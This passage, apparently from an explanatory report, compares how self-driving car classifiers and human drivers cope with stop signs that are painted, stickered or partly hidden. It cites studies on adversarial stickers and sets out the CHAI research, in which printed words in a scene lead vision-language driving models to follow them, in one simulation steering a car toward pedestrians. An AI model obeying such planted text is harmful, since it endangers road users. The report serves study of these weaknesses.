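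Memory makes it easier to plant a false sign, because the car has to detect it only once. For the SIB method, the same kind of calculation gives 87.6% for making a false stop sign appear and 45.1% for hiding a real one. Whether the car takes a stop sign for a speed limit depends on the view from far away if it keeps its first reading, or on the nearest view if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test which rule the cars follow.

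### Maps and cross traffic

A car can get the location of a stop sign from a map even if paint covers the sign's whole face. Fortune (2020) reported that carmakers were adding map data so that their systems would show the proper speed limit. But Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that read signs with a camera, and found no mention of combining the camera with another source for 12 of them. That doesn't prove the 12 brands use the camera alone. The rooftop test couldn't measure the value of maps, because no map included its temporary signs.

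Maps also go out of date, and a car that uses both a map and a camera needs a rule for when they disagree. A Belgian mobility group, johanna.be, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in 30 km/h zones. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, the screen showed the wrong limit in 90% of the zones, even when the system had correctly read a 30 sign moments earlier. A car may therefore read a sign correctly and still not use the reading. An old map that overrode the camera could cause this, and so could other faults.

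A car that misses a stop sign may still avoid a crash by detecting other traffic. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writes that a self-driving car would sense cross traffic and brake hard, though he cites no test of this. Braking can only prevent a crash if the other vehicle comes into view early enough. When a hedge or a parked van hides the side road until the last 10 metres, a car at 30 mph can't stop in time. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports a fatal crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla ran a stop sign with its driver assistance on. Whatever the reason the car didn't stop at the sign, no other safeguard prevented the collision.

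### Signs that give written orders

Some experimental vehicles use a vision-language model to decide what to do, and words in the scene can influence such a model even if they cover none of the stop sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wording, colours and positions that would make a model follow a printed instruction. They succeeded in 81.8% of cases with the driving model DriveLM and in at least 87% with a small robotic vehicle. A sign reading "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme, but in another it sent the simulated car towards pedestrians on a crossing. All the tests took place in simulation or controlled settings, according to TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers*, and success rates in the driving tests differed widely between the two models. For such a vehicle, a few legible words beside the sign could matter more than paint across its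 face, so coverage would be a poor measure of the risk from graffiti.

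## How much damage can people tolerate, and how do they compare?

Nobody seems to have tested how much of a stop sign can be covered before drivers no longer recognise it, so there is no human threshold to compare with those of classifiers. Experiments with other objects suggest that most people can still name a familiar object when about half of it is hidden. The best networks in those experiments came within a few percentage points of people's accuracy, except when the covering was full of holes, like a fence. Drivers can also respond to an unreadable sign by slowing down or looking at the junction, but there is little evidence on how often they do.

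### People and networks on the same German signs

GTSRB began as a competition between programs, and its organisers tested people on the same pictures. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, divided the 12,630 test pictures among 32 people, with each picture going to one person. Participants saw the cropped sign at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, then clicked on one of the 43 classes. To find out how well a single skilled person could do, the researchers tested eight people on a separate set of 500 pictures and asked the best of them to classify the whole test set.

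The table shows the percentage of signs read correctly. The "unique" signs are those with a very distinct shape, presumably including the stop sign.

| Reader | All signs | Speed limits | Danger signs | Unique signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of CNNs | 99.46 | 99.47 | 99.07 | 99.22 |
| Best person | 99.22 | 98.32 | 99.21 | 100 |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84 | 97.63 | 98.67 | 100 |
| Multi-scale CNN | 98.31 | 98.61 | 98.03 | 98.63 |

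The committee, a group of CNNs that classify each picture together, made about 68 mistakes, and the best person made about 99. A later CNN reached 99.71% accuracy, or about 37 mistakes, according to the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum.

People and networks had trouble with different signs. More than 70% of the best person's mistakes were on speed limit signs, which are hard to tell apart when the picture is too small to show the digits clearly. More than 15% of the committee's mistakes came from one diamond-shaped priority sign, in pictures so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly disappeared. The committee also misread a few signs because of reflections or graffiti, but Stallkamp and colleagues report that people read these signs easily.

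Those few pictures are the most direct comparison of people and networks on real graffiti, but the paper doesn't report how many there were or how much of each sign the paint covered. We can learn little about graffiti from the overall scores, because most of the signs in GTSRB are undamaged. People scored perfectly on unique signs, which shows that they very rarely misread a stop sign in ordinary conditions, even from a small crop.

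The test also put people at a disadvantage, because they had to read the signs from camera images. The best person made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across, and the 32 people made none on signs more than 75 pixels across. With the 2,000-pixel focal length from the earlier example of an approaching car, a 76 cm stop sign reaches those sizes at about 34 and 20 metres. A driver sees the sign directly, and someone with normal eyesight can read letters that span a twelfth of a degree, so in good light the 25 cm letters on a stop sign should be legible from about 175 metres.

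### Objects partly hidden by other objects

The best evidence on heavier covering comes from pictures of animals, people and aeroplanes, so it applies to signs only indirectly. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced IRUO, a collection of pictures of 23 kinds of object, cropped from videos in which real objects often blocked the view. The pictures are grouped by whether the object is fully visible, up to half hidden or more than half hidden.

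Twenty people each classified 200 pictures from a set of 552. The researchers left out blurry and very small pictures so that the covering would cause most of the mistakes. They gave the networks further training on fully visible objects only. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks each kept on the most heavily hidden objects.

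| Reader | Nothing hidden | Up to 50% hidden | Over 50% hidden | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84% |
| Swin-B with Mixup (transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 | 82% |
| ResNeXt-50 (CNN) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 78% |
| VGG-16 (CNN) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 | 73% |
| CompositionalNet (built for occlusion) | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 | 65% |

The best transformer, trained on blended pairs of pictures (Mixup), was less than 3 points behind people in both groups of hidden objects. ResNeXt-50, the best CNN in the table, was 17 to 18 points behind. But it was already 15 points behind when nothing was hidden, so most of its shortfall has little to do with occlusion. CompositionalNet, designed specifically to handle hidden objects, did worst in every group.

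The transformers may have succeeded partly because they compare every patch of a picture with other patches and can give some of them more weight. In a picture of a mostly hidden tiger, a transformer called ViT linked the visible parts of the tiger to one another and gave little weight to what was in front of the tiger.

The human scores are slightly inflated, because Kassaw and colleagues removed the two people who did worst compared with others on the same pictures. The transformers date from 2021 or earlier, so newer networks may well have caught up with people on this test.

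People kept 91% of their accuracy on uncovered pictures when up to half of the object was hidden, and 84% when more was hidden. By the 90% standard used earlier for cars, their threshold for these objects would be roughly half hidden. This estimate is rough because each group covers a wide range of occlusion. People can probably tolerate more covering on a stop sign, because they don't need fine detail to tell a red octagon from other signs, whereas some of the IRUO pictures required them to tell a parrot from other birds.

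### Fences, branches and other coverings with holes

The gap between people and the best transformer grew when the covering was finely divided. Kassaw and colleagues call this property diffuseness and measure it as the average share of a covered pixel's neighbours that are uncovered. A wire fence scores much higher than a solid sticker, which scores close to zero because only the pixels along its edge have uncovered neighbours.

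One experiment covered pictures of objects with solid grey boxes, grids or slanting lines. Swin did about as well as people when boxes covered most of the picture, but much worse with grids and lines. At 70–90% coverage, the difference between the two kinds of covering was about 9 points. Another experiment covered a quarter, half or three-quarters of each picture with a regular pattern of small squares. Squares 4 pixels wide or smaller hurt Swin more than people, while squares 16 pixels wide made little difference to the gap.

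This is probably because Swin starts by cutting the picture into patches 4 pixels wide. A large square hides some patches completely but leaves others clean, and the network can still use those. Smaller squares can cover part of every patch. If a stop sign filled a picture 224 pixels wide, each patch would span about 1.4 cm of the sign.

Each experiment used only five people, who classified 50 pictures each, and the researchers drew all the coverings digitally. They write in their summary that coverings with holes are especially harmful to CNNs, but their detailed comparison with people includes only Swin, so it doesn't show how far CNNs would fall behind people.

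If the result holds for signs, drivers should outperform classifiers most when a hedge or bare branches partly hide a stop sign, and least when a plain sticker covers part of it. An overgrown sign would then be harder for a car to recognize than a stickered sign with the same coverage, at least in a single frame.

### People also fail suddenly

The averages in the IRUO table fall gradually, but recognition of a single picture can drop suddenly. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest piece of a photograph that people could still recognise. They repeatedly cropped a picture or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. Most people can name the object in a minimal recognisable image, but most fail on each of five slightly reduced versions of it.

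The reductions are small, but they often make recognition fall sharply. In one example from Ullman's *Minimal Images Class*, a set of slides about the research, 93% of people recognised a fragment and only 3% recognised a slightly reduced version. In another pair, recognition fell from 88% to 16%. More than 15,000 people took part in the research.

The size of the collapse is called the recognition gap:

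$$\text{gap} = p_{\text{minimal}} - p_{\text{reduced}}$$

The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise a minimal image minus the share who recognise a reduced version of it. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, the average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision programs on the same pictures. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the programs of the time did not.

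That conclusion is open to doubt, because the search chose these pictures at the points where people's recognition dropped sharply. A network may fail just as suddenly on a different crop. If the network's sudden failure fell between the two versions in only one picture out of seven, its average gap would be about 0.14, however abrupt each failure was.

The slides also report an average of 16.9 minimal images per class, so people can recognise an object from many different fragments. This could explain why they tolerate heavy covering but then fail abruptly. Paint that ruins one fragment of a stop sign leaves others, perhaps a corner of the octagon or part of the word. Recognition should fail only when the paint has ruined the last useful fragment. Nobody seems to have searched for the minimal images of a stop sign, which would be a good way to learn which fragments drivers need.

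### The extra time people need

People take longer to recognise a partly hidden object. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017), Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues showed people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 25 to 150 milliseconds, with only randomly chosen parts visible. People chose the right category 80% of the time when 35% of the object was visible, and 59% when 10% was visible.

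With five categories, a guess is right 20% of the time. If people guess evenly whenever they don't recognise an object, the share they actually recognise is

$$r = \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

where $a$ is their accuracy. That gives 75% with 35% visible and about 49% with 10% visible.

Some trials replaced the picture with a pattern of visual noise, which is thought to interrupt the brain's processing. The noise made partly visible objects much harder to recognise, but affected whole objects only at the shortest viewing times. *Beyond core object recognition* also found that interruption impaired recognition only when objects were occluded.

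Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, cite studies in which occlusion delayed the brain's responses to particular objects by about 50–100 milliseconds. A car at 30 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 100 milliseconds, which hardly matters to a driver who needs 30 metres to stop. The hardest pictures can take much longer to recognise. According to the title of a 2020 paper listed on the Weizmann Institute's project page *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, recognition of minimal images develops for up to seconds. The same car travels 27 metres in two seconds.

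Tang and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the extra time for recurrent processing, in which signals loop back through the same network instead of passing through once. AlexNet and other networks without loops did worse than people when less than 40% of the object was visible, and adding loops to AlexNet improved its results. But the researchers had trained these networks only on whole objects.

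Kang and colleagues trained 23 networks on overlapping pictures of clothes, with 50–75% of the rear item hidden. A deep network without loops did nearly as well as the best network with them. Loops and extra layers therefore seem to be two ways to get enough processing steps, so a sign classifier doesn't need loops like the brain's to handle a half-hidden sign.

### Noticing the damage and using the junction

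Knowing that something is in the way helps people work out what is behind it. Tang and colleagues found that people recognised objects better when a black surface visibly covered parts of them than when those parts were simply missing. In an experiment with people, Kang and colleagues found evidence that identifying the object in front helps them identify the one behind.

A driver can use the same knowledge on a painted sign by treating the paint as something added to an octagon. An ordinary classifier has no separate label for "stop sign with paint on it". The Qualcomm system that estimates how occluded each sign is would give a car some of the information a driver gets by noticing the damage.

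Drivers can also see the junction. *Driver stopping behavior at stop-controlled intersections with sightline limitations* reports camera observations at three T-junctions with stop signs. At two, corner buildings blocked drivers' view of the cross traffic, which explained some of the variation in how drivers stopped. So drivers respond to the layout of a junction as well as to its sign. The study wasn't about damaged signs, so it can't show whether drivers would have stopped without a legible one. Many drivers also fail to stop at the line even when the law requires it, according to the paper, so recognising a sign doesn't guarantee the right response.

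A driver who slowed down when unsure would get a closer view of the sign and need less distance to stop. With gentle braking, a car that needs 30 metres to stop from 30 mph needs 13 metres from 20 mph. A self-driving car could also slow down whenever its classifier's margin was small, although this wouldn't help with stickers that produce a confident wrong answer.

It is unclear how often drivers slow down for a defaced sign. Iowa State University warns that abnormal-looking signs can confuse drivers or delay their reactions, and that vandalism of stop and yield signs makes serious collisions more likely. If the warning is right, seeing the junction and driving cautiously don't fully make up for a damaged sign. Researchers could measure this in a driving simulator by varying how much of a stop sign is covered and recording where drivers begin to brake.

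### Do designed stickers pass for graffiti?

Eykholt and colleagues published a photograph of real graffiti next to their own design. The two look similar, but the photograph doesn't test what drivers notice. Chen and colleagues kept the letters on their stop signs readable, but tested the signs only on detectors.

The experiments that tested people used other kinds of alteration. Stallkamp and colleagues had people name real signs, a few of which happened to have graffiti. Hosseini and colleagues showed people photographic negatives of signs, and people in the studies by Kassaw, Tang and Ullman classified objects other than signs. These results make it likely that most drivers would still recognise a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it, since the outline, colour and most of the word remain visible.

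Drivers could read the sign correctly and still find the stickers odd enough to report. Stickers that look like graffiti may escape suspicion, but road crews as strict about stop signs as those in North Carolina might soon remove them anyway.

In a fair test, drivers would see stop signs, some with real graffiti and others with designed stickers covering the same area. They would say what each sign means, whether anything is wrong with it, and whether someone seems to have altered it to mislead a machine. The test could also check Mobileye's claim that McAfee's tape would fool human drivers too.
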